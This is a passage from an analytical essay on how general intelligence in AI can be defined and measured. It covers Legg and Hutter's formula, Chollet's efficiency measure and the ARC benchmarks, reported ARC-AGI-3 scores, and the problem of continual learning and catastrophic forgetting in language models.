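Even in a sensible language, the weights favour simple environments very strongly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, a 2019 paper on comparing agents, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 determine almost the whole score. An agent that mastered every short puzzle but could not handle anything as complicated as running a hospital might lose very little of its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the definition. Without it, Legg and Hutter would need another reason for these weights.

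Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so they test for some and accept the uncertainty. This is a fair defence of the formula as a definition, but the choice of language would still be a problem even if we could calculate the score.

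### Tests for any kind of system

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has tried to build tests on similar mathematics. His C-Test, first published in 1998 with Neus Minaya-Collado, consists of letter series like those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because the series alternates between one sequence going forwards in steps of two and another going backwards. Hernández-Orallo calculates how hard each item is, whereas psychologists usually find out by trying it on people. His measure of complexity also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable.

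Legg and Hutter report that the C-Test gave reasonable results when tried on humans. In 2007 they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. Each item has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the test less sensitive to the choice of language. They mainly criticise the test because the test-taker only has to observe a pattern, not act. They also complain that a program made of a few specialised tricks can score respectably on an IQ test while being nearly useless for anything else. A program written to continue letter series could presumably do the same on the C-Test. The items also depend slightly on human culture, since they assume that the test-taker knows the alphabet.

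This work grew into universal psychometrics, a programme for measuring humans, animals and machines by the same methods. In 2017, Hernández-Orallo published a long survey of evaluation methods and a book on the subject. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) complained that AI researchers had largely ignored the recommendations in both.

In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and others proposed a way to measure generality separately from average success. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) has since taken it up. The method is to arrange tasks by difficulty and look at where a system succeeds. Suppose there are ten tasks with difficulties from 1 to 10, and one system solves tasks 1 to 5 while another solves 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Both have the same average, but the first is dependable up to difficulty 5, while the second fails tasks throughout the range.

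Generality is one divided by the spread of the successes. The first system's successes have an average difficulty of 3, and their squared distances from that average are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. The spread is the square root of 10, so the system's generality is about 0.32. For the second system, the sum is 40 and the generality is about 0.16, half as much. Generality has to be read together with the level of ability, however, because a system that solves only the two easiest tasks has a generality of about 1.41, higher than either of these systems.

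The method also needs a scale of difficulty, and the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. If we rank tasks by how hard people find them, a machine that reliably does everything that is easy for machines will appear to succeed at random, and we will call it narrow. Ranking them by mathematical complexity avoids this, but the ranking again depends on the choice of language.

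### Must the frame be human?

Chollet thinks this search for a neutral measure is a mistake. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. If we tested people on running, swimming and throwing, their results would correlate, and we could extract a general factor. Human bodies can also do far more than evolution prepared them for, such as climbing Everest and playing basketball. But they are unfit for nearly all of the universe, from the surface of Venus to interstellar space.

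He believes that minds follow the same pattern. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points. When they are asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can fit shapes together well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

Chollet concludes that a system can only be general over some range of tasks, and whoever measures it has to say which range. He thinks the value of one range over another is entirely subjective, and that we would not recognise a system as intelligent if its abilities did not overlap with ours. He says human-relevant tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess for now. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's measure and universal psychometrics, and calls a human frame of reference "necessary". He does not deny that a very different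 intelligence could exist or be valuable.

Chollet's claim about what we can assess is too strong if taken literally. A computer could generate thousands of environments that no human cares about, test a machine in them and add up its rewards. We would get a score, but it would be hard to say why anyone should want a high one. Chollet's argument is better understood as a claim about what the score means, and in that form it is hard to reject. Leike and Hutter's results support it, because we still need some other basis for choosing how to weight the environments.

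The argument justifies a human standard only for the choice of tasks, and a fairly loose one. A task can be relevant to humans even if they cannot do it, as with predicting protein shapes. The argument also does not determine how well a machine must perform. Chollet wants researchers to compare machines with people, but he sees no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper limit, and he expects that machines could have a broader range than humans.

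Chollet argues that to compare a machine fairly with a person, we have to know what each of them started with, because programmers can build in so much knowledge of a task that the machine has nothing left to work out. Chess players must have learned chess, so we can safely infer that they could learn other things, but we cannot infer this about a chess program. Chollet therefore wants tests to assume only what people seem to be born with. Following a theory from developmental psychology, he lists this as expectations about physical objects, beings that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry. A machine with more built-in knowledge than this should not take such a test, and a machine with less would take it at a disadvantage.

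This extra condition comes from wanting a fair comparison with people, and does not follow from the claim that only human-relevant tasks can be assessed. A warehouse owner can test a robot on human-relevant tasks without asking what its makers built in. If she expects it to handle problems its makers never thought of, she should ask, since they may have prepared it only for the problems on the test. Even then, she does not need it to think like a person. Chollet treats whatever happens between the starting knowledge and the finished skill as a black box. He recommends building human starting assumptions into general AI systems, but that is advice on how to succeed. His measure, which is based on how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, puts a condition on learning that needs a separate defence.

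### Strange intelligence

Choosing a range of tasks still leaves the problem of adding up the results. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no right way to do it. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort them into types or weight each type. One weighted list could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible list could give it a very different number.

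A single score for general intelligence might be defensible if one underlying capacity produced success at every kind of task. The right weights for the tasks would then be those that measured this capacity best. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people are equipped for a variety of specific mental operations. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated processing, as engineers found when they tried to make computers do it, but it is not clear that this ability belongs with solving verbal puzzles. Yet a definition that left out vision would exclude a large part of human thinking and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

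Chilson and Schwitzgebel also don't think that making humans the standard solves the problem. They argue that "human-level intelligence" is a shifting standard, because people stopped regarding chess as a peak of intellect once machines had mastered it. They also call it vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. Finally, they see little principle in choosing humans, since apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and it is unclear why apes shouldn't be the standard instead.

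People achieve their goals only in a small range of environments, and most of our plans would fail in the deep sea. We cannot sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. It would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by our performance in its environment, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we risk judging machines just as unfairly. They expect any search for neutral weights to be hopeless or to produce many equally arbitrary composites. Legg and Hutter's formula fits the second description well, because its weights depend on which of many possible languages is chosen.

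If intelligence has no single scale, AI cannot progress along one from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant systems" for machines that are strong at some tasks and weak at others. Such a machine might never be like a human overall.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose to speak of familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, in its behaviour or its mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is the strangest we have met, since it did not evolve, has none of an organism's needs and gets its goals from its makers. The terms are openly anthropocentric, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to a scale that favours human strengths but is presented as objective. They add that who "we" are also needs explaining, because a student will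 find a classmate's thinking more familiar than a hunter-gatherer's.

On this view, we should expect even a very capable AI to fail sometimes at things that look trivial to us. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs respond consistently to features of images that people cannot see, which weakens critics' claim that these errors prove the program never grasped what it was looking at. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence. Neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score is enough on its own to show whether a system has general intelligence.

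The philosopher Tim Crane also rejects a single scale, for a different reason. In an interview with Alex Arnold, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), he says that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". We use it to judge how well someone thinks, and the judgement depends on the context. A person who is poor at mathematics may have sharp insight into other people, and we call that intelligence too. Psychologists can study what people can do, but Crane thinks there is no further fact about the nature of intelligence for them to discover. If he is right, any use of the word involves a human judge, but the thing judged need not resemble a human, since we also judge bridges and arguments.

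Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument still allows some comparisons of general intelligence. Suppose a third agent, C, joins A and B from the earlier example and earns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. C does at least as well as A and B in every environment and better than both in the second, so it ranks first under any weights that count every environment for something. A comparison can also be reliable when one agent isn't ahead everywhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure, even though chess programs beat us at chess. Only a very odd set of weights would reverse that ranking.

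A single number is a poor way to compare two systems when each is far ahead of the other on many things that matter, as with a language model and a person. The number also leaves out more when abilities correlate weakly, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say. Benchmark scores correlate strongly among current AI models, so one number probably leaves out less when comparing two models than when comparing a model with a human.

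### Defining generality relative to a range of tasks

A measure can be useful even if there are other reasonable ones. Fitness has no single ingredient or agreed formula, but Chollet points out that it is still a useful concept, and he offers his own definition of intelligence as one of many that may be valid. A company can still choose between A and B without a neutral ranking. If its work consists mostly of environment 1, it should choose A. If the three environments come up equally often, the two agents are equally good, averaging about 0.53 each.

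Dhar and colleagues suggest measuring a model's generality instead of asking whether it is intelligent. They define generality as expected performance over a stated list of tasks, weighted by how often each comes up. This doesn't require believing in a hidden quantity called intelligence or having a permanent list of important tasks. They also argue that tests of "intelligence" predict usefulness poorly. When they compared models' scores on puzzles from Chollet's ARC benchmark with people's preferences among the models' answers, the rankings differed considerably.

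Their proposal needs a diverse sample of tasks that is representative of some larger set. They have in mind the work people use the models for. That is a human standard for choosing tasks, but it is based on what people want done rather than what people can do. Someone interested in how a machine would cope on a distant planet would need a different sample.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds this kind of relativity into the definition of AGI. On his account, it makes no sense to call a system an AGI until we specify a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to measure performance, and a budget of resources. The budget covers computation, memory, training examples, time and the use of outside tools. He says claims that leave out these specifications are undefined, and so neither true nor false.

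He rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition because people differ widely in upbringing, education and access to tools, so there is no fixed level to match. Even if we agreed on a representative person, that person's abilities would reflect a narrow range of circumstances. "Able to solve any problem" is no better, because some problems are provably unsolvable by any computer, and once we restrict the list to solvable ones, that restriction determines what the definition means.

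The definition can also take account of uneven abilities. Majumdar considers both a system's average performance and the level it reaches on nearly all tasks, for example on 95 per cent of them. Excellent results in one area can make up for failures in another under the first measure, but much less under the second. The better measure depends on the use, since a research assistant who is often wrong but occasionally brilliant may be worth having, while a driver like that would not be.

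Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose its status as an AGI. For example, if the definition requires success on 95 per cent of tasks and a system achieves exactly that, making the tasks it fails slightly more common will take it below the threshold. The result concerns a yes-or-no verdict, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If performance on each task is a number between 0 and 1, shifting 1 per cent of the probability from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01. This is a good reason to report generality as a matter of degree, which Chollet also recommends, as do Chilson and Schwitzgebel.

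He also shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every system, whether that system is an AGI. The same is true of almost any interesting property of what programs do, and we can still collect evidence by testing. But the result counts against plans in which an AI would certify its own general intelligence before improving itself further.

A definition of this kind need not refer to humans, but people can put a human standard into any part of it. They can take the tasks from human jobs and set the pass mark at the performance of a typical professional. Majumdar defines AGI by what a system does, not by the program inside it, so the definition mostly leaves out how the system does the tasks. The exception is the resource budget. Limiting a machine to the amount of language that a child hears before starting school makes human learning part of the definition. Most current language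 models would fail under that limit because they were trained on more language, but they might pass without it. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they have allowed it different amounts of experience.

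## Must a general intelligence learn from as little experience as a person does?

If general intelligence were a collection of skills, it would not matter how a machine acquired them, and limiting its experience would make little sense. Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, defined the field in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. McCarthy, as Hernández-Orallo paraphrases him, thought machines should do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. Chollet cites both to show how long the field has been divided. If McCarthy was right, a general intelligence has to be good at learning.

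The argument for requiring a general intelligence to learn from little experience is that nobody can list every task in advance. A new law comes into force, or a patient has a disease that only a dozen people have. Any system will sooner or later meet a task that its stored skills don't cover, and it will have to learn. The amount of experience it needs limits which tasks it can learn. A system that needs a million examples cannot learn from twelve patients, however much it knows about other things.

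In this argument, people set the standard for how much experience should be enough, but a machine need not use that experience the way a person does. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer science site, instead makes learning part of the definition of general intelligence, so a system that learns poorly counts as narrow even if it has some capabilities we would call intelligent.

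### Chollet's formula

Chollet's measure is the most carefully worked-out version of the view. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. In slightly simplified notation, Chollet writes it as

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

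Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value somebody places on reaching that level. *C* is one possible course of practice, including the situations the learner meets and the feedback it gets, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only the courses after which the learner reaches *θ*, so a learner that succeeds some of the time scores lower than one that always does.

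The fraction compares what the learner worked out for itself with what it was given. Each term is measured relative to the shortest program that does the task well enough. *P*, prior knowledge, is the share of that program that the system contains before it starts. *E*, experience, is the information about the program that practice supplies, as a share of the program's length, counting only what is relevant to the task and new to the learner. *GD*, the difficulty of generalising, is the share of the program that would still be missing given both the starting system and the simplest program that handles the practice cases perfectly.

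Suppose the shortest adequate program for a new card game is 100 bits long. Ann's starting knowledge covers 20 bits and practice gives her another 20, which leaves 60 for her to bridge. Her score is the share she bridges divided by the sum of the shares from starting knowledge and practice, or 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5. A machine with 60 bits built in also gets 20 from practice and has only 20 to bridge, so it scores 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25. The three shares add up to one here only to keep the arithmetic simple. Both end up playing equally well, but Ann scores six times as high. A machine with all 100 bits built in would score zero, even if it won every game.

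Chollet denies that stored skill is intelligence because developers can give a program as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data. He regards the finished program as a product of intelligence, which for a chess program was the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it.

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's cannot be computed and depends on someone's opinion of which tasks matter. It would also give odd results for anyone who learns over a lifetime. For example, it would rate an experienced doctor below the student she used to be on a routine case, because she already has most of the solution. Chollet avoids this by assuming that a learner starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, which isn't true of adults or language models. He says the definitions could be extended to lifelong learning.

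Chollet's formula counts only relevant information when it measures a model's experience. If a model has read a million recipes, they add almost nothing to the total when it learns a card game. This is more lenient than judging the model by the size of its whole training set, which critics often cite as proof that it learns inefficiently.

### A child's experience and a model's

The usual comparison between children and language models counts words. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute, twelve hours a day, for four years would hear 105,120,000 words. It calls this estimate "ludicrously high" and suggests the real figure is ten to a hundred times lower. It puts the training text of language models at "multiple billions of tokens", where a token is a word or part of one. Ten billion tokens would be about a hundred times the high estimate for the child,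 and between a thousand and ten thousand times the likelier ones. Other critics count training text in trillions of tokens and describe a millionfold gap.

The other standard example is driving, which a teenager can learn in about twenty hours of practice. Developers of self-driving cars have used far more recorded driving than any person could do.

Both comparisons leave out most of the experience the person draws on. Before learning to drive, the teenager has spent sixteen years seeing, moving and judging distances, which at fifteen waking hours a day is nearly 88,000 hours. Much of that experience is relevant to driving. The small child hears words while looking at the things they refer to, and can point and ask. Sight can't be the full explanation, since children who are born blind learn to talk too. Adults have also had years of schooling from teachers who chose the examples for them.

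Children and language models also end up with different skills. A four-year-old speaks one or two languages, while a model can write in dozens and answer some questions about law and chemistry. Chollet himself says that we can compare the efficiency of learners only if they reach the same level of skill on the same tasks. We should therefore ask how much text a network needs to talk as well as a four-year-old, and we can't learn that from the size of a commercial model's training set.

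Critics say that under the usual scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to its size and its data, even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed for a given accuracy at predicting text only about tenfold. If so, size alone will not close the gap between models and people, which is a factor of thousands. But people are poor at predicting the next word, so equal accuracy at that task is an odd standard. A small gain in prediction may also bring a large gain in some useful skill, or none.

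Some defenders of the models want to count evolution as part of human experience, since it took countless generations of animals to produce the human brain. On this view, a newborn is already a trained system. *AI Learning Efficiency* answers the simplest version of this argument well by pointing out that genes don't vary with the language people speak, so they can't contain English. The human genome holds about 700 megabytes and has to specify the rest of the body too, while even a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs about 12 gigabytes for its weights. Evolution more likely gave us a way of learning than knowledge of a particular language.

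The size of the genome shows how much information evolution stored, but not how much experience it took to find that information. A good learning method may be short to write down and still take a great deal of experience to discover. Someone judging how good a finished learner is can ignore that experience, but someone asking whether machines are a wasteful route to intelligence should count it, and evolution then looks wasteful as well.

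Another way to compare models with people is to treat training as the model's evolution and in-context learning as its learning. We would then count only the examples a trained model needs to learn a new task. Some defenders say that models look more efficient than people by this measure, for instance at picking up an unfamiliar language from their input. But training gives a model far more than evolution gives a baby. It includes things people learn from other people, such as the rules of chess and the periodic table, so the human counterpart of a trained model is an educated adult.

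Chollet's formula allows this way of counting, because *P* includes everything a system contains at the start, wherever it came from. We need a set of tasks that are new to both the educated adult and the trained model.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published such a set with his definition in 2019 and called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. The test-taker has to work out the rule, then choose the size of the "after" for a new grid and draw it. In one puzzle a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle, and in another the answer is the shape that appears most often. The puzzles use no words or facts, only the knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with. Everyone gets the same few examples, which keeps experience equal. Chollet also kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so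 that developers could not prepare for them.

At first, his evidence about people came from only three people with high IQs, at least one of whom solved each puzzle. He called his hopes for the test "highly speculative" and admitted that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict anything else.

Machines did badly for years. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted. Language models grew enormously over the next few years, but this made little difference to scores. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent using test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*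 reported that o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, then scored 87.5 per cent using a great deal of computing. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, gives 41 per cent for o3 on a low setting.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People need about five minutes for each puzzle, compared with thirty seconds in the original. ARC Prize (2025) reported that plain language models scored zero and reasoning systems only single figures, while at least two people had solved each puzzle. The forum post puts the average person at 60 per cent. GPT-5.2 later reached 52.9 per cent at $1.90 a puzzle, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that this was already better than the people tested, so the human score is disputed.

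Some of this progress came from practice rather than from better learning on the spot. A developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the results, millions of times. The winners of the 2025 competition used artificial puzzles openly and scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the large commercial models also had practice, whether or not anyone intended it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as bare numbers, without naming the test or explaining which number stood for which colour. The model nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code ARC uses.

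In Chollet's terms, practice of this kind raises *P* and lowers *GD*, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence. (Whether models solve the puzzles by the rule a person would use is a separate matter.)

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Players have to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet suggested that a better test would measure how much feedback a test-taker needs before it can do a task reliably. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that by counting actions, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning.

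For each level, the scorers divide the human action count by the machine's and square the result. A machine that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that needs ten times as many gets a hundredth.

To measure human performance, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once and without practice. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, and based the human standard for each level on the median number of actions taken by those who completed that level.

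ARC Prize describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by humans, which is true of the group but not of each person in it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all 25 games, most attempts failed. People finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent, even though the public games are easier than the private ones.

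At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum writer called the contrast between 100 per cent for people and less than 1 per cent for models "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get a striking result. The criticism of the human figure is fair, but the squared penalty cannot explain the models' low scores, because ARC Prize stops a machine after about five times the human number of actions. A machine that finished every level just before that limit would still score about 4 per cent, so Opus 4.6 must have left most levels unfinished.

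Some of the failures were plainly failures to learn. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. They could detect what an action had done but not work out the general rule behind it, and sometimes they finished a level without learning the game. They also mistook new games for ones from their training, which suggests that extensive prior knowledge can interfere with learning something new.

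Other obstacles had less to do with learning. A model plays through a harness, a program that passes it the state of the game and sends back its moves. The original harness discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost whatever it had found out early on. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense old messages instead of losing them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* says the main difficulty is perception, since a model has to recognise shapes in a table of numbers. But *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on one public game with a specially designed harness, so it could evidently make out the grid. With the same harness, it still scored zero on another game.

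### Astra's scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested in two harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results. From one request to the next, the Standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long records. The table shows Astra's scores at each setting for how much it reasons before acting.

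| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. Many news reports instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness. TNW explained the mismatch when it corrected its own coverage in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

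The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer than the Standard harness for comparing Astra with people, because human players also remember their reasoning between moves and do not have to rely on their notes alone. Astra's lowest score with the Provider Adapter is 34 points above its best in the Standard harness, so remembering helped it more than extra reasoning did.

At its maximum setting in the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player. ARC Prize writes in its report that it had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games.

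Developers have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which appear in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. They can hardly improve on 99.9 per cent, but they could still raise the score in the Standard harness. ARC Prize also runs a competition on the private games under much tighter conditions, with each entry limited to nine hours on a single graphics processor and no internet connection.

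### What Astra learned and what it brought along

Astra's result is strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot learn anything new from a little experience. The games were private and nobody told Astra the rules or the aim. It worked them out while playing and recorded them in its own compact shorthand, which tracked object positions, the controls and the next steps of its plan. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet had said in advance that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The best score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in about six months, even without the Provider Adapter.

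The test counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. Chollet's 2019 paper mentions computation and energy as other things an efficient learner might save, and people presumably still use far less energy.

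Counting actions also leaves out *P*. Astra had been trained before it played the games, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar games its training included. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and it tries to keep systems built for the test off its official ranking, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar artificial games, its small number of actions would be weaker evidence of its ability to learn. The human players also had prior experience, and some of them had surely played a lot of video games.

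The result therefore supports the claim that the finished model can learn this kind of game from less experience than people need. It does not show that a developer can produce such a model from as little experience as it takes to raise a child, because a slow, resource-intensive process can produce a quick learner, as evolution did.

It is also uncertain how far Astra's quickness extends beyond the games. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover a small part of that. Their rules are fixed and their goals definite, unlike those of running a business or bringing up a child. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but his organisation does not claim that the model is AGI.

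### Does it matter how long the learning took?

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues argue that current models already have general intelligence. They reject the requirement that a general intelligence learn efficiently, because an ability still counts if it was learned slowly. One person may take two years to learn French and another ten, and both may end up speaking it equally well.

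Chollet could agree that her French is real and still say that it tells us little about how she would do with Finnish. To predict that, we would want to know how she learns. The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that skills learned slowly aren't real, but it doesn't show that those skills extend to anything new. Part of this disagreement is about whether "intelligence" should mean what someone can do or how well they learn. The rest is about how a trained system copes with unfamiliar tasks, and Astra's games are better evidence of that than a count of training words.

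Others think generality can come from the data. A general learning method might produce a general intelligence from whatever data it gets, but an ordinary method might also do so from very general data. People who believe this often think humans became general this way, through knowledge inherited from others. The engineers who sent astronauts to the moon included people who had built rockets for years, so no one had to work out spaceflight starting from what people knew on the savannah.

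*ARC-AGI-3* argues that how a system learns matters in judging its intelligence. According to the paper, reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covered it well and there is an exact way to check the answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field. That exaggerates the difference, because people need such knowledge too. A brilliant lawyer can't diagnose a fault in a jet engine, but she could learn to without anyone first assembling a training set for her.

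AI companies have to assemble training sets, and they pay experts in one field after another to write examples and mark answers. This can work for any field that is large and stable enough to repay the cost. The companies also spread the cost over every copy of the model, whereas each child has to learn from scratch. If a million children each hear 10 million words, they hear 10 trillion in total.

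However, if only a dozen people have a disease, a million cases of it cannot be collected at any price. For tasks like that, it is reasonable to require a general intelligence to learn from about as few cases as a good doctor would, or fewer. This requirement applies to the trained system when it meets the new task. It is not a reason to limit the system's whole training to what a child hears, since we call the doctor intelligent even though she spent twenty years in education.

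## Does a system that does not keep learning count as general?

A doctor who has learned to recognise a rare disease from a dozen patients will still recognise it next year. A language model can sometimes find the same pattern when given those cases in one conversation, but it starts the next conversation without what it learned. The doctor is capable of continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills without losing old ones. Some critics think a system that lacks this ability can't have general intelligence, however well it does in a single conversation.

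### Why a model in use stays the same

A model's weights normally stay fixed in use, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Cost is only one reason developers keep the weights fixed. If every remark altered the model, hostile users could teach it to be racist, and even friendly ones would probably make it forget some of its training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned that the safety tests a developer ran before release may not be valid for a model that keeps changing.

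That leaves the input as the place to hold new information. The largest inputs hold one or two million tokens. An article in *Transformer* equates two million tokens to about 25 novels, and at three-quarters of a word per token they come to 1.5 million words. An employee who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day would fill that space in fifty working days, after which some of the text would have to be removed to make room for more. The article compares chatbots that rely on saved notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

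Fixed weights don't rule out lasting learning in principle. Saving a file doesn't change a laptop's processor, but it can let the laptop do something it couldn't do before. A frozen model with enough space to store notes could go on learning for years, if it wrote down the right things, found them again when they mattered and could use them. Whether models can do this well enough is a practical question.

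### Why new training can damage old skills

One alternative is to keep training the model on new material as it comes up, but this can wipe out old skills, often suddenly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago.

Suppose a tiny network predicts café bills by adding one weight for coffee and one for cake. It has been trained only on £6 orders for both, and its weights are 3 and 3. Its developers now train it on customers who order coffee alone and pay £4. These bills include no cake, so training raises the coffee weight to 4 and leaves the cake weight at 3. The network now predicts the new bills correctly, but it predicts £7 for coffee and cake instead of £6. Weights of 4 and 2 would have fitted both kinds of bill, but training would have reached them only if the developers had mixed in some of the old bills.

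In a large model, each weight contributes to many skills, so a change that helps one can harm others that nobody was checking. According to Transformer, brains avoid much of this problem by dividing the work. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap very little, while the cortex changes slowly. Language models have nothing that does the job of the hippocampus.

The usual remedy is to mix old material with new. As one reader commented, *Transformer* exaggerates when it says that developers must retrain a model on everything it has already learned plus the new material. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes developers who took Meta's LLaMA 2 and trained it further on a mixture of Japanese and English. The model's performance improved as they added more data. They did not have to build a Japanese model from scratch,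 but they did need English text. Developers also have to choose the proportions, because adding more of the new material usually improves results in the new field and worsens them elsewhere.

Another remedy, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA can describe a change to all of them by multiplying together two tables of 8 × 4,096 numbers. The tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, 0.4 per cent as many as the layer has weights. If the add-on does harm, the developer can remove it. But such a compact description can express only fairly simple changes. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for adjusting recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

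### The worker who never grows into the job

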